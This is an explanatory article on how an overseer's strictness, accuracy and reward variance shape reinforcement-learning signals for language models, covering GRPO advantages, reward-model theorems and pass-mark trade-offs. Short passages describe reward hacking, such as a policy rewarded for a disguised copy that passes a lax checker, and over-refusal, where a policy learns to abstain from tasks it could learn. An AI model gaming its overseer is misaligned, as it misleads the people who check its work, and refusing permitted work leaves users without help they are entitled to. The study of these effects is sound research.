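# When a stricter overseer gives a worse training signal

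## What is a strict overseer, and how does a model learn from its verdicts?

Reinforcement learning trains AI models by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an overseer scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants, improve their mathematics and programming, and train robots. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The overseer can be a person, an automatic checker such as a set of software tests, a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate an output), or a discriminator (a network trained to distinguish a model's outputs from real or expert ones).

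A policy learns only from differences among the scores that its own attempts receive. A stricter overseer often produces a better policy, but it can also give every attempt the same score, and then the policy has nothing to learn from, even if every verdict is correct.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a simple example of an expert whose skill makes it a bad teacher. An agent learns to build a tower of blocks by imitating a more capable expert. The expert stacks quickly, and its tower stays up 99% of the time. Whenever the agent stacks that fast, its tower falls. The agent could succeed by stacking slowly, but the expert never demonstrates this. An agent that learns by imitation will more likely stack fast and fail, because the expert does at least do that 1% of the time.

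Christiano raises this as part of what he calls, following Daniel Dewey, the reward engineering problem. The problem is how to set rewards, with the help of someone smarter than the agent, so that an agent that learns to earn them also behaves well. The expert could "dumb down" its stacking, but finding a method within the agent's abilities can be much harder than doing the task, because the expert must understand the agent's limits in detail. Christiano suggests a remedy called "meeting halfway", which trains a discriminator to tell the two builders apart and uses its output to make the expert's behaviour more like the agent's, though he was not at all sure it would work.

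Researchers saw this effect in the early 1990s in work on behavioural cloning, which trains a program to copy recorded actions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) recounts that highly trained mentors, who visited few situations, produced less reliable clones than mentors who made more mistakes. A robotics contest in 2026 produced a very similar result. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to push letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 mm of clearance. Their scripted teacher could read the simulator's internal state and almost always succeeded. The student saw only a camera image and its own joint positions. After learning from 1,541 plain demonstrations, it solved 13 of 80 test episodes.

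The reasons were mundane. The teacher paused for up to 13–25 steps for things to settle, while the student acted in bursts of 8. A student that reached a pause therefore received a frame labelled "hold", held, received the same frame again and never left. One network scored 0 out of 240 this way. The teacher also gripped the peg exactly where it planned to, so it never demonstrated how to handle an off-centre peg, which the student often had. Zhang and colleagues added deliberate errors with recoveries and had the teacher take over when the student got into trouble, which brought the count to 34 of 80. Shortening the pauses, releasing the peg sooner and making a few smaller changes raised it to 61, with 6% fewer episodes. The official score on the task eventually rose from 0.44 to 0.88, but the final version used more than twice the data and the fixes were introduced in bundles, so nobody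 can say how much each one contributed.

These are all cases of learning by imitation. An overseer that scores attempts instead of demonstrating them can, in principle, teach the agent to stack the tower slowly even if nobody has shown it how. For this to work, the agent must try the slow method at least occasionally, and the overseer must give it a good score when it does.

### From scores to updates

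*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy samples several outputs for a prompt, and the overseer scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group, then shifts the policy towards the outputs that scored higher. Training repeats these steps over a large set of prompts, often for thousands of batches.

The shift follows a rule called the policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the common core of the main algorithms. For a prompt x and an output y it reads:

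∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the average reward that training tries to raise, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces the output y given the prompt x. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better y scored than the average attempt at the same prompt, and E is the average over the policy's own outputs. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

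Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it much less noisy. The algorithm does have to get the average from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, trains another large network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and takes the average of the group itself, 64 outputs per question in the original experiments. The advantage of attempt i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

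Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a policy writes four summaries of an article, and that on a fair ten-point scale they deserve 8, 6, 5 and 3. The overseer gives 1 to any summary that reaches its pass mark and 0 to the rest. With a pass mark of 8 the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.25. The deviations from the mean are 0.75 for the best summary and −0.25 for each of the others. Their squares average 0.1875, whose root is a standard deviation of 0.433. So the best summary gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. The same four summaries under other pass marks come out like this:

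| Pass mark | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 8 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every score is equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so in practice the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator and the advantage comes out as zero. Every verdict in the table is correct by the overseer's own pass mark. But the policy learns nothing from this group when the pass mark is 9, just as it learns nothing when every summary passes. At a mark of 8, the policy is pushed away from the decent summary worth 6 as strongly as from the poor one worth 3.

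Rare successes can still give a strong training signal. If one output in a group of 64 passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 7.9, because the standard deviation it divides by is so small. Some researchers consider this a bias and leave out the division, which would cut the advantage to 0.98. Lambert notes that this gives less weight to questions where only a few attempts succeed, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

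### Four things "strict" can mean

People call an overseer strict for at least four different reasons, and the reasons come apart easily.

A strict overseer may have a high pass mark. For example, a program might pass a tower only if it counts ten blocks in a blurry photograph. But the program deducts nothing for a collapse, cannot detect a wobble and could not build anything itself. It also wrongly fails a sound ten-block tower whenever one block is hidden behind another.

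There is good evidence that a judge's harshness is separate from its accuracy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges agreed with human scores about equally well, with correlations between .47 and .56, yet the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points on average. Sunkavalli studied grading, not training, but the effect on training follows from the formula for the advantage. If an overseer takes 200 points off every output, the group's mean also drops by 200, so the advantages do not change. This kind of harshness does matter when there is a pass mark. With a fixed pass mark, the worst-case share of false fails in Sunkavalli's data was 56%, and calibrating the judge against human-scored essays reduced it to 10%.

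An overseer may instead impose a heavy penalty. One example is a pressure plate that deducts nine points when a block hits the floor, in a task that otherwise requires a tower of just two blocks. The plate can't judge workmanship, and it deducts the nine points even if a passer-by bumped the table. For language models, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule of this type for tests: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The penalty grows as t rises, but what counts as a correct answer stays the same.

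Being good at spotting flaws is a separate trait. An inspector might notice every block that is a millimetre out of line, write it all down, and still pass the tower. This inspector sets no real pass mark, deducts nothing, and may be very bad at stacking blocks. The inspector's verdicts can also be wrong, if some of the towers that pass are about to topple.

Lastly, an overseer can be more competent than the learner, as Christiano's expert is, without being strict. An expert builder may still approve a building after a glance, whether or not it is sound. Skill at a task doesn't even guarantee the ability to spot flaws in it. In Christiano's example, an agent that has to draw an original picture copies an existing one with modifications. The agent needs only one source picture to make the copy, but an overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying, so even an overseer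 much smarter than the agent can miss it.

Researchers disagree about how much a gap in competence hurts, and the best evidence comes from distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce a larger one's reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported a "learnability gap", in which small students often did worse with long chains of reasoning or a large teacher than with simpler material. The gap was generally larger for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to move a teacher with 3 billion parameters towards the style of its student, which had half a billion, while still rewarding the teacher for correct answers. The student's average over four reasoning benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.5, and the teacher got no worse. The correctness reward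 and the choice of method seem to matter, because a cruder version that trained the teacher to mimic the student directly went badly. In a preliminary test on questions about dates, the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% over 80 steps. Its students peaked at 38.5% during that time and ended at 29.0%, slightly below where they had started.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, are more sceptical about the gap, though they do not deny it. They found that in most configurations of an influential earlier experiment, distillation had made the students worse, whichever teacher they had. That experiment had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage. When they reran the comparison on tasks where distillation helped, they saw signs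 of the gap in eight of eleven tasks when the teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well or better. The gap is therefore real, but it is a poor reason to pick a weak teacher by default.

Accuracy, a fifth and separate property, is how often the verdict matches the truth. An overseer can fail a good output (a false rejection) or pass a bad one (a false acceptance). Raising the pass mark on a sloppy checker usually reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, without making the checker any less sloppy.

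### Three ways the training can go wrong

One failure is that training produces no gradient. In an all-fail group, like the bottom row of the table above, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Rad and colleagues show in a simplified model of GRPO that if a policy has no chance of producing a correct answer, learning never starts, even with a perfect checker. More samples do not help in that case, because this kind of training amplifies what the policy already does sometimes. A milder version occurs when the scores differ only slightly, a condition known as low reward variance.

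The policy may also get a clear gradient towards doing nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which, at one setting, a correct answer scores 0.15, a mistake scores −0.85 and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 85% likely to be right. In a group of one correct answer, two mistakes and one abstention, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.15 and the abstention +0.83. If mistakes had scored 0, the abstention would have got −0.58, the same as the mistakes. On a harder question, where the policy makes three mistakes and abstains once, the abstention gets +1.73, the same as the one good summary in the earlier example, and GRPO makes all three attempted answers less likely.

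Developers may want exactly this from a model that answers factual questions, since a bluff can do more harm than an honest "I don't know". It becomes a failure when the policy could have learned the task with practice, because once it stops attempting the task, it has no new attempts to learn from. Over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is the best-known case.

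The remaining danger is that training pushes the model towards fooling the overseer, or more broadly towards earning a high score in a way the designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a small language model trained on school mathematics problems was rewarded for formatting its answers properly but not for getting them right. After 80 steps, 97% of its answers had the right format, but its accuracy had improved only a third as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. The model did not deceive the checker, which judged format well.

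Strictness matters when the model can't succeed honestly but can succeed with a trick. Suppose three honest drawings fail and a disguised copy passes. The copy gets +1.73, and the policy moves towards copying as strongly as it would have moved towards good work. An overseer that was better at detecting copies would catch this one. An overseer with a higher pass mark but no better detection may only fail more of the honest drawings, so that the copy is the only drawing in the group to be rewarded.

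## Why can a more accurate overseer train a model more slowly?

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in a benchmark where it gives the higher score to the output people preferred. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy leaves out the distance between the scores, which the policy also needs. A reward model could put every pair in the right order but score the better output 0.5001 and the worse one 0.5000, and the policy would then learn very slowly.

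They define the two properties as follows. Write r for the reward model's score and r* for the true reward, meaning the quality the developers actually care about. For a prompt x and a random pair of outputs y and y′:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)) ]

reward variance = E[ (r(x, y) − mean)² ] = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

In the formula for variance, y and y′ are independent outputs of the current policy. So reward variance depends on the policy as well as the overseer, and differences in reward between outputs that the policy rarely produces have little effect on it. Reward variance also doesn't measure accuracy, since an overseer that scored outputs at random would have high variance.

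The four summaries from the earlier example, worth 8, 6, 5 and 3, form six pairs. If the policy writes each summary equally often and the overseer reports the true marks, accuracy is 100% and the variance is 3.25. Dividing every mark by 1000 leaves accuracy at 100% but divides the variance by a million. If the overseer instead uses a pass mark of 8, it ranks three pairs correctly and ties the other three. A tie between unequal outputs counts as an error, so accuracy drops to 50%. The variance drops to 0.19. With a pass mark of 9, accuracy and variance are both zero. A pass/fail overseer can be perfectly accurate in this sense only when the truth is itself pass/fail, as with the final answer to a sum.

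### A policy with two outputs

The link between variance and learning is easiest to see in a policy that can produce only two outputs, a good one that scores 1 and a bad one that scores 0. Let a single parameter θ set the probability p of the good output, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward J is then simply p, and its gradient is

dJ/dθ = dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The reward variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which also comes to p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, although the policy has far more left to learn and the overseer's verdicts are just as correct. (The gradient is equally small at p = 0.99, but there it does little harm.)

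The slowdown in p is worse, because a given change in θ also moves p less when p is near zero. If the algorithm takes very small steps along the gradient, p grows at a rate of p²(1 − p)². This rate is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, which is about 640 times slower. Getting from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units of training time, and 95 of them are spent getting from 1% to 10%.

Giving the two outputs closer scores has a similar effect. If the scores differ by only d, the gradient becomes d · p(1 − p) and the variance becomes d² · p(1 − p).

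Language models have vastly more outputs and parameters, but a version of the same result holds for them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for one prompt obeys

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · C · std(r)^(2/3)

where V(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt, L is the length of the output, C measures how sensitive the network is to its parameters, and std(r) is the square root of the reward variance. The bound holds however bad the average reward is. The same problem affects proximal policy optimization. Adam, the standard optimizer, does not cure it, since Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch and a prompt with nearly equal scores still contributes next to nothing.

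They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, and found a considerable number in three of its seven datasets. On these prompts, the pretrained model's likely outputs all scored about equally badly, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs were not enough to fix this. A short phase of supervised training on good answers worked best, because its gradient does not vanish in the same way. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

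### What the theorems prove

The 2025 paper turns this into statements about time. Let t be the training time until the average true reward on a prompt has risen by some chosen amount. Then

t ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold, but the actual delay can be longer. In the two-output example, when squeezing reduces the variance a thousandfold, the gap d shrinks about 32-fold and training takes about 32 times as long. To prove the bound, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, which rules out the gradient growing quickly once training starts.

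Their most striking theorem compares two reward models. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes t as long as you like, and an almost completely inaccurate one with

accuracy ≤ 2/|Y| and t = O(1/π(y⁺))

Here |Y| is the number of possible outputs, and π(y⁺) is the starting probability of some sufficiently good output y⁺. With a thousand possible outputs, the second, inaccurate reward model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The accurate model trains the policy slowly because it gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores y⁺ far higher than any other output, so the policy moves towards y⁺, and the model's mistakes on nearly all the other comparisons hardly matter.

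The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, in either order, so it shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine training speed, not that accuracy does harm.

The best reward model also provably depends on the policy. Take two good outputs, A and B. One reward model gives +1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for B. Now take two policies with the same average true reward. One produces A fairly often but B with a probability of at most 1/T², for some large number T, and the other does the reverse. Let t be the training time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount. When a policy trains with the reward model that favours the output it already produces, t = O(1), meaning it stays bounded as T grows. With the other reward model, t = Ω(T), meaning it grows at least in proportion to T. Both reward models act like overseers with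 an extremely high pass mark, and each trains one policy quickly and the other slowly.

All three theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which require the probability and score of every possible output. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The two theorems that compare reward models also assume a tabular policy, in which every output has its own parameter, so learning to write one good summary does nothing for a similar one. Ordinary language models do generalise between similar outputs, so only the lower bound on time covers them.

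The results also apply only to training by policy gradient. Some developers instead use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N generated outputs. Only the order of the scores matters there, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because human ratings are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth instead. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different mix of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. They made a sixth, "flat" reward model by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

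| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM itself) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

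The training algorithm was RLOO, which is similar to GRPO. It compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. It sampled two outputs per prompt.

The flat reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs (each half a pass through the prompts), training on a learned reward model could even raise the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. The true reward had a lower variance than all five learned models. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

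These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be extreme, so their exact size is uncertain.

The correlation between variance and true gain was weaker in three repeats with a smaller Pythia model, at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Adding accuracy to the measure improved the prediction every time.

The advantage of high variance also fades with longer training. The true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may even fall, because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward while moving less from their starting point.

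Other runs trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the reward model with the lowest variance did best, raising true reward by 0.176, compared with 0.108 for RM-Gemma-2B. Variance seems to matter most when it is very low. When all the reward models have reasonable variance, accuracy can easily matter more.

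### Does dividing by the standard deviation solve the problem?

GRPO divides each score's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. The scores 8, 6, 5 and 3 have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80, which gives advantages of +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. If the overseer divides every score by 1000, the deviations and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink with the scores. For two outputs that score 8 and 5, they change from +3 and −3 to +0.003 and −0.003.

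The flat reward model in the Pythia experiment had this kind of squeeze, so GRPO should repair most of the damage. Razin and colleagues did not test this, because they ran GRPO only with the four public reward models. In those runs, RM-Gemma-2B again had the highest variance and the largest gain in its own score for all three language models, but again never the largest true gain. For two of the three language models, the best average result came from the reward model with the lowest variance, though for one of those two the differences were within the noise. The GRPO runs therefore support the claim that a large score gain is not the same as real improvement, and provide little evidence on whether a flat but accurate overseer trains a model slowly under GRPO.

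Dividing cannot restore distinctions that a pass mark has erased, such as the gap between the summaries worth 6 and 3 when both fail.

For pass/fail scores, the effect of the division has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G attempts pass, GRPO's update for the prompt is

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

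Here s₊ and s₋ are the average directions that make the passing and failing attempts more likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing by σ changes the multiplier from σ² to σ. In the two-output example with very large groups, the gradient therefore changes from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). It rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, and from 0.0099 to 0.0995 at p = 0.01. The gradient on the hard prompt (p = 0.01) is then about 5 times smaller than on the prompt with p = 0.5, rather than about 25 times smaller.

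Much of this gain disappears in groups of ordinary size, because most groups on a hard prompt contain no success. With eight attempts per group, GRPO gets only 54% of the large-group gradient at a pass rate of 5%, and about 26% at a pass rate of 1%. At 1%, the gradient on the hard prompt is about 18 times smaller than on the prompt with even odds, which is not much better than 25 times smaller.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the division as a change of goal. Plain policy gradient maximizes the pass rate p, while GRPO roughly maximizes the arcsine of √p, which rises more steeply when p is close to 0 or 1. Both goals have the same optimum, a pass rate of 100% on every prompt, and the choice between them mainly changes which prompts get the most weight during training. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either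 goal.

According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division has also repeatedly made training more stable and allowed models to learn from fewer samples. But it can amplify noise in the scores. Suppose four summaries are equally good and the overseer's scores differ only by random jitter of a thousandth of a point. After the division, the jitter looks like a real difference in quality, and the policy is trained to favor whichever summaries happened to score higher. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that grows in proportion to 1/(reward variance), other things being equal. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can also amplify noise, and when Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change.

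Dividing by the standard deviation also leaves a bias in place, because it only rescales the advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that on prompts with a pass rate below one half, the estimated advantage of a correct answer is too low on average. Groups with no successes drop out, so the remaining groups make the prompt look easier than it is. With a true pass rate of 1% and eight attempts, a lone success scores 0.875 above its group's mean when it should score 0.99 above, and each failure scores 0.125 below when it should score only 0.01 below.

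### Is accuracy really such a poor guide?

An earlier experiment suggested that the most accurate reward model is not always the best one to train with. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at different stages of training so that their accuracy varied. On all three tasks, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

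This is weaker support for the variance theory than it may seem. Even the most accurate reward models were right only 69–77% of the time, and the judges that evaluated the finished policies were also reward models, with accuracies of 70–78%. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one, but for factuality its scores were less variable. Chen and colleagues mostly attribute the result to overfitting, and they tested only one dataset and one reward-model architecture.

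Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared accuracy with the gain in true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then tried a measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, since training will not make such an output more common. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

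They also found a case in which a stricter overseer teaches faster, and reward variance alone does not explain it. Suppose a policy produces an excellent output 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. In a simple policy, the push towards an output is its probability times its advantage (its score minus the average), so the excellent output gets 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one gets 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37. The push towards the mediocre output is about 26 times as strong. Once the policy produces almost nothing else, the reward variance falls to nearly zero and training stalls. If a stricter overseer scores the mediocre output −1 as well, only the excellent output has a positive advantage, so training moves the policy directly towards it.

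Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to the mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the outputs are unrelated. If the mediocre output resembles the excellent one, learning to produce the mediocre output may help the model learn the excellent one.

Researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One overseer gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and a stricter one gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the stricter overseer taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both overseers tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions quickly with half points but failed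 under the stricter rule. The stricter rule can only work if the model sometimes follows both instructions by chance.

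## What happens when almost every attempt fails?

A strict rule can teach a policy only if some attempts pass, so it matters how often a whole group fails. Suppose the policy passes a prompt with probability p on each attempt and makes K independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability

(1 − p)^K

When every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, as with the four summaries under a pass mark of 9. Giving failures a lower score would not help, because the mean would fall by the same amount.

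*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that every attempt in a group of 16 fails as 18.5% at a pass rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20% and 0.33% at 30%. The chance rises steeply at pass rates below 10%, reaching 85% at 1%.

These figures are for a single prompt. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so its average pass rate is misleading. Suppose the policy passes 20% of its attempts on half of the prompts and none on the other half. Its average pass rate is 10%, but 51% of its groups fail completely, compared with 18.5% if every prompt had a 10% pass rate.

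Larger groups of attempts catch more of the rare successes. For an even chance of seeing at least one success, the policy needs about 0.69/p attempts, where p is the pass rate. That is 7 attempts at a pass rate of 10%, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* when they trained models to recover from corrupted reasoning, which the models could almost never do at first. They point out that a larger group takes more computation and doesn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

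### Ten decisions and two pass marks

Suppose a task consists of ten decisions, and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the overseer requires all ten to be right, the pass rate is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and 79.5% of groups of eight attempts have no passing attempt. If it requires at least eight of the ten, the pass rate rises to 38%, and only 2% of groups have no passing attempt.

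The lenient rule has a cost, because it also rewards mistakes. At this level of skill, an attempt that passes contains about 1.5 wrong decisions on average, and the update reinforces them along with the right ones. The lenient rule also runs into the opposite problem as the policy improves, since a group in which every attempt passes gives no signal either. The table counts both kinds of group:

| Chance of getting each decision right | Pass rate, all ten required | Groups of eight with no signal | Pass rate, eight required | Groups of eight with no signal |
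|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99% | 5.5% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 80% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3% | 93% | 56% |

At 0.9 the comparison is reversed. The strict rule gives a signal in nearly every group, while under the lenient rule every attempt passes in more than half of the groups.

Under the lenient rule, any one of the ten decisions changes the verdict only if exactly seven of the other nine are right. With fewer, the attempt fails either way, and with more, it passes either way. Under the strict rule, a decision changes the verdict only if all nine others are right. When the policy gets each decision right 70% of the time, a given decision changes the verdict 27% of the time under the lenient rule and 4% under the strict one. At 99%, the figures are 0.3% and 91%. They are equal when the policy gets each decision right 6/7 of the time, or about 86%.

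### The RL perceptron

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) built this choice into a model of learning they could solve mathematically. The student is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and goes left or right depending on the sign. A second perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, defines the right answer. In each episode, the student makes T decisions about random inputs and earns a reward only if at least n match the teacher's.

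The reward doesn't identify which of the student's decisions were right. A rewarded episode moves the weights in favour of all T decisions the student made, including the wrong ones, and an unrewarded episode leaves the weights unchanged. This model has no groups and no average to subtract, so a single failed attempt has the same effect as an all-fail group in GRPO.

When the number of inputs is very large, the randomness averages out. Two quantities then describe the whole training run: the length of the student's weight vector and how closely it lines up with the teacher's. Simulations with 900 inputs matched the resulting equations well.

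Under the strictest rule, n = T, learning begins with a long plateau. An untrained student gets half of its decisions right, so with T = 13 it earns a reward once in 8,192 episodes. As it improves, rewards become more frequent and its accuracy rises quickly. Patel, Lee and colleagues found that a lower n shortened the plateau but made the student less accurate later on. They call this a speed-accuracy trade-off.

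Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, calculated the size of both effects. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, so that c is 0 for a random student and 1 for a perfect one. The student gets a decision right with probability P = 1 − arccos(c)/π, and c changes at the rate

dc/dξ = [η / (q√(2π))] · h · (1 − c²) − [η² / (2Tq²)] · B · c

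Here ξ is training time (the number of episodes divided by the number of inputs), η is the learning rate, q is the length of the student's weight vector and B is the pass rate. The first term is learning. The second is noise, because every update also turns the weights in a random direction. The pass mark affects learning through h, the probability that one decision settles the verdict:

h = C(T−1, n−1) · P^(n−1) · (1 − P)^(T−n)

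C(T−1, n−1) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose n − 1 things out of T − 1.

At the start of training, c is 0 and P is ½. The noise term vanishes, and the product of the powers of P and 1 − P is the same for every n. Relaxing the rule from "all T" to "at least n" therefore multiplies the initial slope of learning by exactly C(T−1, n−1), which is 36 when the rule is eight out of ten.

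More leniency speeds up early learning only up to a point. With ten decisions, the multiplier peaks at 126 when the student needs five or six right, then falls back to 1 when it needs only one. In that last case, the student passes 99.9% of its episodes by guessing, and at first it learns exactly as slowly as a student that needs all ten. The comparison assumes the same learning rate and initial weight length, and it covers only the first moments of training.

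Near the end of training, the strict rule has the advantage. Write e = 1 − P for the error rate. As e shrinks, h shrinks in proportion to e^(T−n), so under a lenient rule the signal fades as the student improves. Under the strict rule, h approaches 1. With a constant learning rate and weights that are free to grow, the error decays as

e ≈ [ ((T − n)/2) · C(T−1, n−1) · ln(ξ/ξ₀) ]^(−1/(T−n)) if n < T

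e ≈ √[ ln(ξ/ξ₀) / (2πTξ) ] if n = T

where ξ₀ is a fixed reference time. To get a feeling for the difference, set T = 10 and ξ₀ = 1. At ξ = 1000, the formulas give an error of 1.0% for the student that needs all ten and 6.3% for the one that needs eight. To halve its error from there, the strict student needs about five times as much training. The lenient student needs about a billion times as much. The exact values depend on ξ₀ and shouldn't be taken literally, but one error falls roughly with the square root of training time and the other only with a root of its logarithm.

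So in this version of the model, a lenient rule still allows perfect accuracy but makes the last stretch impractically slow. If the length of the weights stays fixed instead, and the learning rate η is small, the error stops falling at a level proportional to (η/q)^(1/(T−n+2)). Cutting the learning rate 16-fold cuts this final error fourfold under the strict rule, but only twofold when eight out of ten are enough. If the student's inputs lack some of the information that the teacher uses, the error can't fall below a certain level, whatever the pass mark.

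An obvious way to try for both a fast start and a good finish is to tighten the rule during training.

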